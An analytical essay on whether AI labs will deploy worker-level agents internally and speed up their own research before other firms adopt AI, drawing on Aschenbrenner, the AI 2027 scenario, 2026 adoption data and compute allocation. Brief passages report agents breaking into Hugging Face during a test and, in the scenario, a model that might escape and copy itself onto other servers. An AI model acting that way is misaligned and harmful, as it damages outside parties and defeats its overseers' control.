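# Internal deployment in AI labs: can AI workers speed up AI research before the wider economy adopts them?

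## The assumption that AI developers will be the first to employ AI workers

The companies that build advanced AI models also use them. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on the assumption that when a company builds the first AI agent able to do a skilled employee's job, it will put the agent to work on its own research while banks, hospitals and law firms are still deciding whether to buy it. Copies of the agent would help to build a better agent, which would help to build the next, and the company could get a long way towards systems that outperform people at everything before most workplaces had changed much. The pace at which ordinary businesses adopt AI would then be a poor guide to how soon such systems will exist. If the assumption is wrong, forecasters would need another reason to expect such fast progress.

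### Definitions

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. This includes a developer's engineers writing code with a chatbot that the company also sells to the public. Some writers define the term more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", which excludes any model that both staff and customers use. The narrower definition identifies models that outsiders cannot examine, but the broader one fits the question of who employs AI workers first, because the developer gets the agent's labour whether or not customers can use the model too.

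External deployment, or release, means making a model available to the public, to customers, or only to chosen partners. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and quoted by Stix and colleagues, also separates internal from external deployment and states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. Electric motors and computers existed for a long time before most firms reorganised their work around them. Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly are usually thinking of slow diffusion rather than slow invention.

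A worker-level agent is an AI system that can take over a skilled remote employee's job with little supervision. Scenario writers often call it a "drop-in remote worker", a phrase that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, uses in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He describes an agent that joins a company, learns its ways like a new hire, messages colleagues, and spends weeks completing a large project alone. In his view, the chatbots of 2024 could not do this because they had no background knowledge of the firm they were helping, could not stay on track beyond the equivalent of a few minutes' thought, and could not operate a computer as a person does.

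The progress multiplier, a term from the scenario *AI 2027*, is the number of weeks of unaided progress in AI algorithms that a developer makes in one week with AI help. With a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers better training methods but not growth in computing power, the other main source of progress. It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so an agent that writes code a hundred times faster than a person may raise it very little. Because the multiplier is relative to unaided progress, a developer with a high multiplier also reaches the point where good ideas run out sooner.

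In the research feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up research further. I. J. Good described this idea in 1965. He wrote that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and he predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

### Aschenbrenner's case for automating research first

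OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and launched it alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thought it strikingly plausible by 2027. He had worked at a leading laboratory, and he also had a financial stake in this forecast.

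In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), the most relevant part of the series, Aschenbrenner argues, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He accepts much of the sceptics' objection that robots are clumsy and biology needs laboratories, so even a brilliant AI would take a long time to do everything people do, but he replies that this does not matter at the start. Researchers at the leading AI laboratories do their jobs entirely on computers, where they read papers, think of questions, write code for experiments, interpret the results and begin again. They also know their own job better than any other, so they will find it natural to train models for it, and the competition between their employers gives them a strong motive.

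The argument also relies on the number of AI workers a developer could run. Aschenbrenner expected fleets of tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. At about a dollar per chip-hour, and at the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (about 33,000 tokens, or word fragments, to the dollar), such a fleet would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He puts human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would match nearly 200 million people working around the clock, or about 100 million if half of the chips go to experiments. A developer would have to teach only one AI worker the job and could then copy it. This estimate leaves no chips for paying customers, so it assumes the developer already uses its whole fleet for its own research.

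Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and he argues that the automated researchers could fit ten years of that progress into one. He claims only a tenfold speedup from a million times more labour because he allows for obstacles, the most important of which he thinks is limited computing power for experiments.

Economists' standard objection to such accounts is that when machines take over most of the tasks in a process, the remaining tasks set the pace. Aschenbrenner accepts this model but says it doesn't apply to his claim, which concerns only one small part of the economy. He writes that people may well be getting haircuts as usual while AI research is already automatic. But he concedes that the objection holds within AI research, where the last tenth of the job may be the hardest to automate and people will hold the work back until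 an agent can do it. He therefore predicts a more gradual timetable, in which partly automated engineers make work 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, systems that can do over 90 per cent of the job make it at least three times faster a year later, and full automation makes it ten or more times faster in 2028 or 2029.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate the rest of the economy only after it automates AI research. If the first automated researchers cannot do some other kind of office work, he argues, they will soon work out how to build systems that can, and they will solve robotics too. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he allows that regulation or social choice could slow AI's rollout in medicine and law, but he thinks this is beside the point once AI research is automated. He also infers that a runaway acceleration in AI research might come before any frightening episode with AI-designed bioweapons,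 because biology is harder to automate, so the world could miss a warning it was counting on.

The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is his claim that an AI researcher's job is fairly straightforward. He supports it with famous breakthroughs that amount to a line or two of code, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. These ideas were easy to write down, but that doesn't show they were easy to pick out from the thousands of equally short changes that do nothing. Aschenbrenner himself describes an intern whose supervisor could predict the results of most of the experiments the intern proposed. An agent would have to acquire that kind of skill, and in 2024 his only evidence that it would was an extrapolation of trends, not a measurement.

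### Who uses which model in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned the same idea into a month-by-month story. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field, with its rivals three to nine months behind.

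"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its best model internally before releasing it. In late 2025 its best public model is Agent-0, but it has finished training Agent-1, which is good at many things and especially at helping with AI research, which OpenBrain has prioritized. In early 2026 its staff use Agent-1 to improve algorithms 50 per cent faster than they would alone. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after several competitors match Agent-0, one of them with a model that anyone can download. In late 2026 it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The US Department of Defense starts to buy directly from OpenBrain, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the process.

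In AI 2027, the turning point comes in January 2027, when Agent-2 is almost as good as the best people at designing and carrying out experiments, and about as good as a weaker member of OpenBrain's scientific staff at deciding which experiments are worth doing. Every researcher now manages a team of AIs. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to copy itself and survive on other companies' servers. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, but AI 2027 says the company in fact wants to concentrate on its own research. Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies know everything that Agent-2 can do. China steals the model in February.

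By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain build Agent-3, which codes better than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at once and intends to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future. Its safety team therefore worries less about customers misusing the model and more about what goals the model may have acquired. In May, Washington has more time before any job losses because the model has not been released. The British government's AI institute does not know about Agent-3, because OpenBrain had promised to share models with it before deployment and had defined deployment as external only. By June, most OpenBrain staff can no longer contribute usefully, and the progress multiplier is 10.

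In the scenario, the rest of the economy gets AI remote workers in July. Rival American companies release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and start-ups promise to disrupt almost every white-collar profession. In September, OpenBrain internally develops Agent-4, which surpasses every human at AI research. The public first learns of it in October, through a leak to the *New York Times*. In the version that ends in a race with China, a system far better than the best people at every mental task exists by December, when outside firms have had a worker-level agent for about five months.

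Competition drives both of the main releases in this story. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after rivals catch up with Agent-0, and Agent-3-mini after they approach the January coder. From January to July, OpenBrain can withhold its best models because it is roughly half a year ahead. If a rival had been only a few weeks behind in January, competition might have led OpenBrain to release Agent-2 as well, and the secret half-year that the plot depends on would have been much shorter.

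Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction of the date. In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Because such a technology could arrive very late, the most likely year can come well before the median, the year by which half of the probability has accumulated. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, which the story places in March 2027, was 2030. The authors also thought that the later stages might go up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote them. The assumption that developers employ AI workers first concerns the order of events and doesn't depend on these dates, since developers could use worker-level agents before selling them whether the agents arrive in 2027 or 2035.

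### Five links

The assumption is really a chain of separate claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the next.

1. The developer adopts first. It puts worker-level agents to productive use before other firms do, whether because it has them earlier or because it can fit them into its work faster. Aschenbrenner's view cuts both ways on this point, since he expects a true drop-in worker to need little of the tedious integration work, or "schlep", that slows the adoption of weaker models, and that would make life easier for every employer.

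2. The developer gives the agents enough computing power. Running them takes inference compute, the computing power that also serves customers, and testing their ideas takes experiment compute. In *AI 2027* OpenBrain spends 6 per cent of its computing power on running Agent-3 copies and 25 per cent on experiments in June 2027. A real company would have to find those shares while paying users wanted the same chips.

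3. The developer keeps its best models inside. The internal lead, the distance between the best model in use at a developer and the best it has released, has to be large enough to matter. Stix and colleagues see two motives for holding back: the agents may be worth more as researchers than as products, and a released model helps competitors. They think that companies may use some of their most capable systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems remain in service.

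4. Research speeds up as a result. The agents have to raise the progress multiplier well above 1, and keep raising it as the models improve. Agents can write most of a company's code without this happening, if something other than code sets the pace.

5. General ability follows without outside use. Systems that AI researchers build for AI research, and train on it, have to become good at law, medicine, sales and management as well, without first spending years at work in those fields and learning from mistakes there.

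If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold about one time in three. They are not independent. A company whose agents greatly speed up its research has more reason to give them chips and keep them from rivals, so if one of the five is true, the others are more likely to be. One failure can also make others more likely. If agents help research only a little, the company has better uses for its chips in serving customers and little reason to keep the agents secret.

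A developer can release a model and still benefit from it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-1. But the company loses exclusive use of the model, and rivals can then use it to speed up their own research. Withholding a model therefore affects who gets ahead, and how much the public can see, more than it affects whether research accelerates at all.

### A strong and a weak version

People who share the assumption can mean quite different things by it. In the weak version, the developer is only some months ahead. Its staff work with an agent that customers will soon have, and the company gains something from the early start. Stix and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Diffusion still matters a great deal on this view, because customers' payments buy the next generation of chips and people outside see each new ability after a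 delay. The weak version can be true even if agents do little for research.

In the strong version, the wider economy hardly matters until late. The decisive advances take place within one or a few companies, and by the time other firms adopt worker-level agents, if they ever get the chance, the developer already has something far better. This version depends on all five links. Aschenbrenner holds something close to it. At least one company has organised itself along similar lines. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will keep any earlier system in-house.

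*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the *AI 2027* team, defends the strong version. It replies to *AI as Normal Technology*, which holds that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks. The reply predicts that within two to ten years, a self-improvement loop will produce models capable enough to make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. It also disputes that people are as cautious as the slow view supposes, citing the chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler after its owner pushed out an untested update, disappeared briefly, then came back and continued answering factual questions for millions of people.

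These two replies support different conclusions. If a self-improvement loop makes diffusion irrelevant, other firms' caution doesn't matter. If firms and households adopt AI quickly, the wider economy is involved from early on, and the developer's head start shrinks towards the weak version. The Grok example is also a rather weak rebuttal, because a chatbot that settles arguments on a social network is not doing high-consequence work, such as treating patients, where we would expect the most delay.

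In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain sells its AI through 2026 and earns $35 billion, and the AI it uses internally is only slightly ahead of what the public can use. From January 2027, the important events happen inside the company. This shift does not require a longer delay before release. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold, a company makes about a year of ordinary progress every month, so a six-month lead, ordinarily one product cycle, would equal five years of research.

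## Why an AI developer can put agents to work sooner than other firms

A developer has its own models before anyone else does, so it would have a head start even if its staff adopted them no faster than its customers did. The fast scenarios also assume that an agent becomes useful to the company that built it within weeks, while a bank that buys the same agent spends a year or two fitting it into its work. Whether this is realistic depends on what slows adoption at other firms and how much of that an AI developer avoids.

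### What holds firms up

An agent is of little use to a firm until someone supplies context, such as which records are current, what the sales team has promised a client and how the office handles exceptions. Supplying it can cost more than the agent saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking the quality of food. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. The paper estimates that firms could technically automate 80 per cent of such visual tasks, but that automation would be worth the cost for only 23 per cent, measured by wages. These figures describe image-recognition systems and 2022 wages. A language model probably needs less customisation, because it can read a firm's documents without special training.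 An AI developer's costs are lower still, because its agents mostly need code, experiment logs and staff messages, which a model can already read, and because it can spread the cost of adapting an agent to research over its whole staff and later over its customers. Like other firms, it still has difficulty handing over unwritten knowledge, such as a senior researcher's sense of which ideas deserve a test.

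Security and legal approval can take months, because a new supplier's software will see confidential data and someone has to accept responsibility for the risk. A developer that runs its own model on its own servers has no supplier to vet, so this obstacle largely disappears for ordinary coding help. It returned in 2026 for the strongest agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, describes the restrictions that followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training and then restored it with tighter limits, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. On 7 August, after early signs that its new model Astra might have critical cyber-attack abilities, OpenAI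 confined the model to higher-security environments. In the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by another 59 per cent, and researchers made up about 85 per cent of the decline by running other models. Staff work with a model before the developer has finished testing it for release, when less is known about it, so they may need stricter rules than customers do.

Liability deters hospitals and law firms in particular from using agents. If an agent misreads a scan and a patient comes to harm, the hospital, the doctor and the software supplier may all dispute who pays. In AI research, a mistake usually means a failed experiment and some wasted chip time, and the company using the agent is also the one that made it, so everyday work carries almost no liability. Liability does arise when a research agent harms an outsider, as happened to Hugging Face, and the developer then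 has no supplier to share the blame with.

Old software slows agents down too. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose product has a core dating from 2012. When its developers took up AI tools, they submitted 44 per cent more pull requests (bundles of code changes for colleagues to check and merge) in code dating from 2022 or later. In older code the gain was 12 per cent, too small to tell apart from chance. The newer code also used more modern languages, so age may not be the whole reason. A young AI company has little old code, so it faces less of this obstacle. An AI developer inside an older company, such as Google, has much more, although its AI researchers may rarely have to touch it.

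Checking agents' output remains an obstacle everywhere, but AI researchers have an advantage because they can run the code to see whether it works and know enough to spot many errors. But code that runs can still give wrong results. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight projects, mostly in biology, in which scientists used coding agents to repair or rewrite research tools. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. One team had agents rebuild a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. The team could check the new version against the original, and the two agreed more than 99.8 per cent of the time on 10,000 fragments from yeast. A new training method has no original to compare it with, and testing it properly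 can take an expensive training run.

Many firms also have to reorganise jobs before they benefit from a new tool. Mert Demirer, an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that companies are still using workflows designed before AI. He recommends smaller teams, with more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software. At OpenAI, some of this reorganisation happened without a plan. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An AI developer still has to reorganise, but this obstacle is smaller because its managers understand the tool and want the change.

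Employees who distrust a tool or fear for their jobs can choose not to use it. The software company that He and colleagues studied gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits and announced a public productivity target. Even so, 113 of the 564 developers in the main sample never used either of the two tools that the researchers tracked, although some may have left before the tools arrived. People who work at AI laboratories have chosen to build AI, and they seem to resist it little. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) includes a survey of what research staff would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. Hypothetical answers to an employer's survey are weak evidence of the agents' value, but they suggest that staff are not avoiding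 them. Researchers may become less enthusiastic when an agent threatens their own jobs instead of their colleagues'.

### The "schlep" argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects worker-level agents to need much less of this integration work, or "schlep", than weaker models do. If models improve faster than firms can integrate them, worker-level agents will arrive while most firms are still adopting the weaker models. He thinks the economic value of AI could then jump suddenly, which he compares to a sonic boom.

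Suppose a firm needs 18 months to fit a model into its work, and developers produce a much better model every six months. By the time the firm finishes, three better models exist, and only firms that could adopt them quickly have benefited. The developer is best placed to do this, but its advantage applies mostly before worker-level agents exist, while integration is still laborious. Once an agent can drop into any company, a bank can use it almost as easily as the developer can, and the developer's remaining advantage is that it had the agent first.

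The example overstates how much a firm loses when a better model comes out. Much of the integration work goes into data connections, access permissions, tests and staff habits, which usually still work with a new model. A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Three new models came out during the study, and developers' output kept rising with the amount they had already used AI. The total gain was 0.54 on a logarithmic scale, of which accumulated use accounted for 0.45 and initial adoption of the tools for 0.14, with a small negative term making up the difference. However, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of experience from those of better models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

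Aschenbrenner's claim that a worker-level agent would be easy to integrate covers only some of the obstacles. An agent that learns like a new employee could pick up context and find its way around old software. But an agent as skilled as a human radiologist would have no licence, no legal identity and no career to lose, so a hospital would still have to approve it, decide who answers for its mistakes, and check its work. The hospital might have the agent on its computers for years before letting it sign a report.

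### Paleka's four levels

Paleka, in *Four views of AI automation*, gives a reason for the developer's advantage that does not depend on other firms being slow. Paleka considers automation at four levels (the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy) and asks at which of them a productivity gain leads to further gains.

An AI lab has more control over its own acceleration than a model, a researcher or the wider economy does. It can identify what is slowing it down and train a model for that work, or record what its researchers do and train a model to do the same. Its managers can also reassign people and computing power. As the lab becomes more productive, it gets better at finding the next improvement. By contrast, Paleka judged that, as of 2025, a model's skill at AI research implied little about how good its successors would be, because so much else affects them. A researcher who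 works faster helps produce better models, but rarely becomes faster again as a direct result. A more productive economy pays for more chips, which speeds up AI indirectly, but democratic and other slow-moving institutions find it hard to optimise for future productivity.

An AI developer can retrain its model, which ordinary customers cannot do. If an agent keeps making the same mistake in a bank's accounts, the bank can rewrite its instructions, add a check or wait for the next version. If an agent keeps making mistakes when it launches training runs, the developer can train the next version on those failures. It needs no one else's permission, and it has people who understand the failures on its own staff. If Paleka is right, the developer will keep adapting agents to its own work faster than customers can, even when everyone can buy the same agents. This conclusion does not follow from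 Aschenbrenner's argument about integration.

Paleka gave no measurements and noted that there were no public studies of automation at the level of the lab. The argument also assumes that labs know where their bottlenecks are, which is doubtful. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. A company that can't yet measure what its agents contribute to research may not know which obstacle to remove next. However, OpenAI also observed that agent use grew faster among its researchers than among its other teams, which supports Paleka's argument. All of these teams worked for the company that made the agents, so early access alone can't explain the difference. Research may suit agents better than other office work does, or OpenAI may have put more effort and computing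 power into helping its researchers use them.

### How long adoption took inside OpenAI

At the start of 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August median use was more than $600 a day, and use at the 90th percentile had passed $7,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these figures at the API prices outside customers pay, so its own costs were probably lower. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analysed the same data, puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so almost all of the increase took place in less than five months.

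Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that staff worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, so these figures also cover people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

Agent use kept growing after that. Median daily spending rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents' daily working time per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at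 least four agents at once. Spending is an imperfect measure of how much work agents do, because it also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

These figures show that adoption took months even where the obstacles were smallest. OpenAI's researchers had no supplier to vet or contract to negotiate, and they could ask the people who built the agents for help, yet in late March the typical researcher was using $14 worth of agent use a day. They may have needed time to learn what to delegate and to change how they worked. Or the agents may have become good enough only in the spring, and researchers adopted them almost as soon as it was worthwhile. OpenAI has not published data that would distinguish between the two explanations. If the second is closer to the truth, a far better agent could spread through a lab within weeks, as the scenarios assume.

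It is also unclear whether OpenAI was ahead of its keenest customers in the spring. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer used $856 worth of one coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026, or about $40 per working day. The median OpenAI researcher had been using about a third of that amount a few weeks earlier, though the two figures are hard to compare because a few heavy users can pull an average far above the median. OpenAI's very high figures date from the summer, after the study ended.

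Outside users were also giving agents longer tasks during these months. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 80.6 per cent of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had made a request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2 per cent had made one that would take more than an hour. Both shares had risen since December 2025.

### Adoption in other firms

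Adoption looks much slower across the whole economy. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18 per cent to 22 per cent between November 2025 and July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Large companies have moved faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit was still 37 per cent.

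These numbers measure different things from OpenAI's, which show how much each person in one department uses agents and don't cover profit. The Census asks each firm a yes-or-no question, so a plumber who writes invoices with a chatbot counts the same as a bank with thousands of agents. OpenAI would have answered yes in both November and July, despite its enormous increase in use. McKinsey relies on managers to describe their own companies, and "scaling" could mean a few departments or nearly all of them. Its 37 per cent covers respondents generally, so we can't tell from it how many of the large companies scaling agents made money from them.

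A fair comparison would measure hours of agent work per employee, in the same month, for people who do similar jobs at different companies. The yes-or-no figures on AI adoption probably exaggerate the gap, because they don't show how much the keenest firms use AI. AI developers' fast-growing revenue is one sign that some customers use it a great deal. A developer's lead therefore depends on the firm it is compared with. The lead may be only a few months over an enthusiastic software company, but it could be years over a small business that hasn't started using AI.

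### Faster code, slower checking

Some delay remains even after people start using agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, the delay moved from writing code to reviewing it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers obtained records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and when. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also compared against colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

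The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. When He and colleagues excluded changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimated ratio fell to 1.46. Two methods that compared AI users only with people who had not yet started using AI gave gains of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, with weak statistical support. The researchers are confident about the direction of the effect but less confident about its size. They consider their estimates closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, because the company had generous budgets, a lot of new code and managers eager to use AI.

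The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to check. The company turned to AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Human reviewers also became less thorough, commenting on about 21 per cent of pull requests, down from about 39 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some reassurance about quality, but that measure would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

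Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

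The economists explain this with a model in which each stage of software production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. To see what this implies, let X be the amount of code, H the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and Y the finished software, with both inputs equally important:

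Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. If X rises to 2.8, equivalent to 180 per cent more code, and H stays the same, Y rises to only about 1.24. Even with unlimited code, Y can't exceed about 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the model has a limit like this whenever the inputs substitute poorly for each other. A firm can exceed the limit only by increasing human effort at the later stages or by automating those stages too.

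### Review inside an AI developer

Demirer and colleagues' data do not cover software that companies make only for their own use, which includes most of the code an AI developer writes for research. That code doesn't need to attract customers, and researchers can discard much of it after an experiment. Some of the delays in the study, such as finding users for a new app, therefore don't apply, but others still do. OpenAI describes its research as a series of steps in which staff design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch errors and finally add it to a major training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and it expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. It has also found that work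 that looks finished can need substantial correction.

Public code suggests that AI developers are already reviewing less of what agents write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the period, at least 17 per cent of pull requests showed signs of AI use. Colleagues reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such signs, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although this gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. Contributors who run fleets of agents had the lowest review rate, at under 30 per cent, but their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from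 who they are. Developers may also be more careful with the private code that trains their most important models than with the code they publish.

An AI developer can respond to a shortage of reviewers more freely than a bank can, because it doesn't need outside permission to let AI reviewers approve its research code. The software company in He and colleagues' study had begun to approve some changes automatically by the end of the study period. If an AI developer did the same with the code that trains its next model, it could save weeks of waiting, but fewer of its staff would know how the model was trained.

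## How developers divide computing power between research and customers

Developers need chips to run agents for their staff. They could use the same chips to train their next model, test researchers' ideas or answer customers' questions, and in 2026 the leading companies had fewer chips than they wanted. The fast scenarios assume that developers will give research a growing share of their computing power. Whether they do depends on how much they value each use and on who pays for the chips.

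### The value of one more chip

Developers need chips to run experiments, to serve models to staff and customers, and to do training runs, which build or improve models they plan to use. Experiments are usually smaller than training runs and test ideas before a developer commits a full run to them. Developers also use existing models to generate training data for new ones, called synthetic data, and to monitor other models.

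A company that wants the most from a fixed stock of chips should keep moving them to whichever use gains most from a few more. Suppose it has C chips and gives x₁ of them to customers, x₂ to experiments and so on, and that V₁(x₁), V₂(x₂) and so on are what it gets from each use. It wants the largest possible sum of the V's while the x's add up to C. If every use has diminishing returns, the sum is largest when

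V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = V₃′(x₃) = …

where V′ is the marginal value, the gain from one more chip. If one more chip would earn $5 an hour from customers but would be worth only $3 an hour in experiments, the company should move chips to customers until the two values meet. Averages don't matter here. The first thousand chips for experiments may be worth a fortune and the next thousand very little.

The marginal value of an hour of chip time used to serve customers is roughly the price per token times the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour, less what resellers charge. A price cut therefore needn't make serving customers less attractive if each chip also produces more tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, and the company said it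 had kept its profit margins because the model also ran more efficiently.

When a rival takes the lead, research becomes more valuable to a developer because customers leave for the better model, but serving customers can become more valuable too. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic on some measures in 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work.

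Investors' expectations matter because investors pay for many of the chips. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that their growth justified unprecedented spending. The need to show growth gives a company a reason to serve people who pay it nothing. About 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT that autumn, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

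A developer can't move every chip freely between research and customers. The largest training runs need many chips with fast connections between them, and companies order capacity long before they know what they will use it for. Anthropic says that it bought the capacity behind its recent growth 12 to 18 months ahead. A more serious problem is that managers know what a chip earns from customers but have to guess what an experiment will be worth. Executives who believe in the research feedback loop will therefore give research more chips than executives who doubt it, even if both see the same accounts.

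AI developers can also rent chips to one another. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has changed its business model to rent out part of its data centres, and its tenants include Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. SpaceX's managers presumably value the rent more than the work their own researchers would have done with those chips.

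### The shares in *AI 2027*

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* by one of its co-authors, projects how a leading developer would divide its chips. The table gives the projected percentages, and its last column comes from the version of the story in which the race with China continues. The total is in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip in 2024.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | April–June 2027 | October–December 2027 |
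|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 27 | 20 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| Experiments | 4 | 6 | 21 | 35 |
| Agents for research staff | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Customers | 33 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total chips (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 9 million | 15 million |

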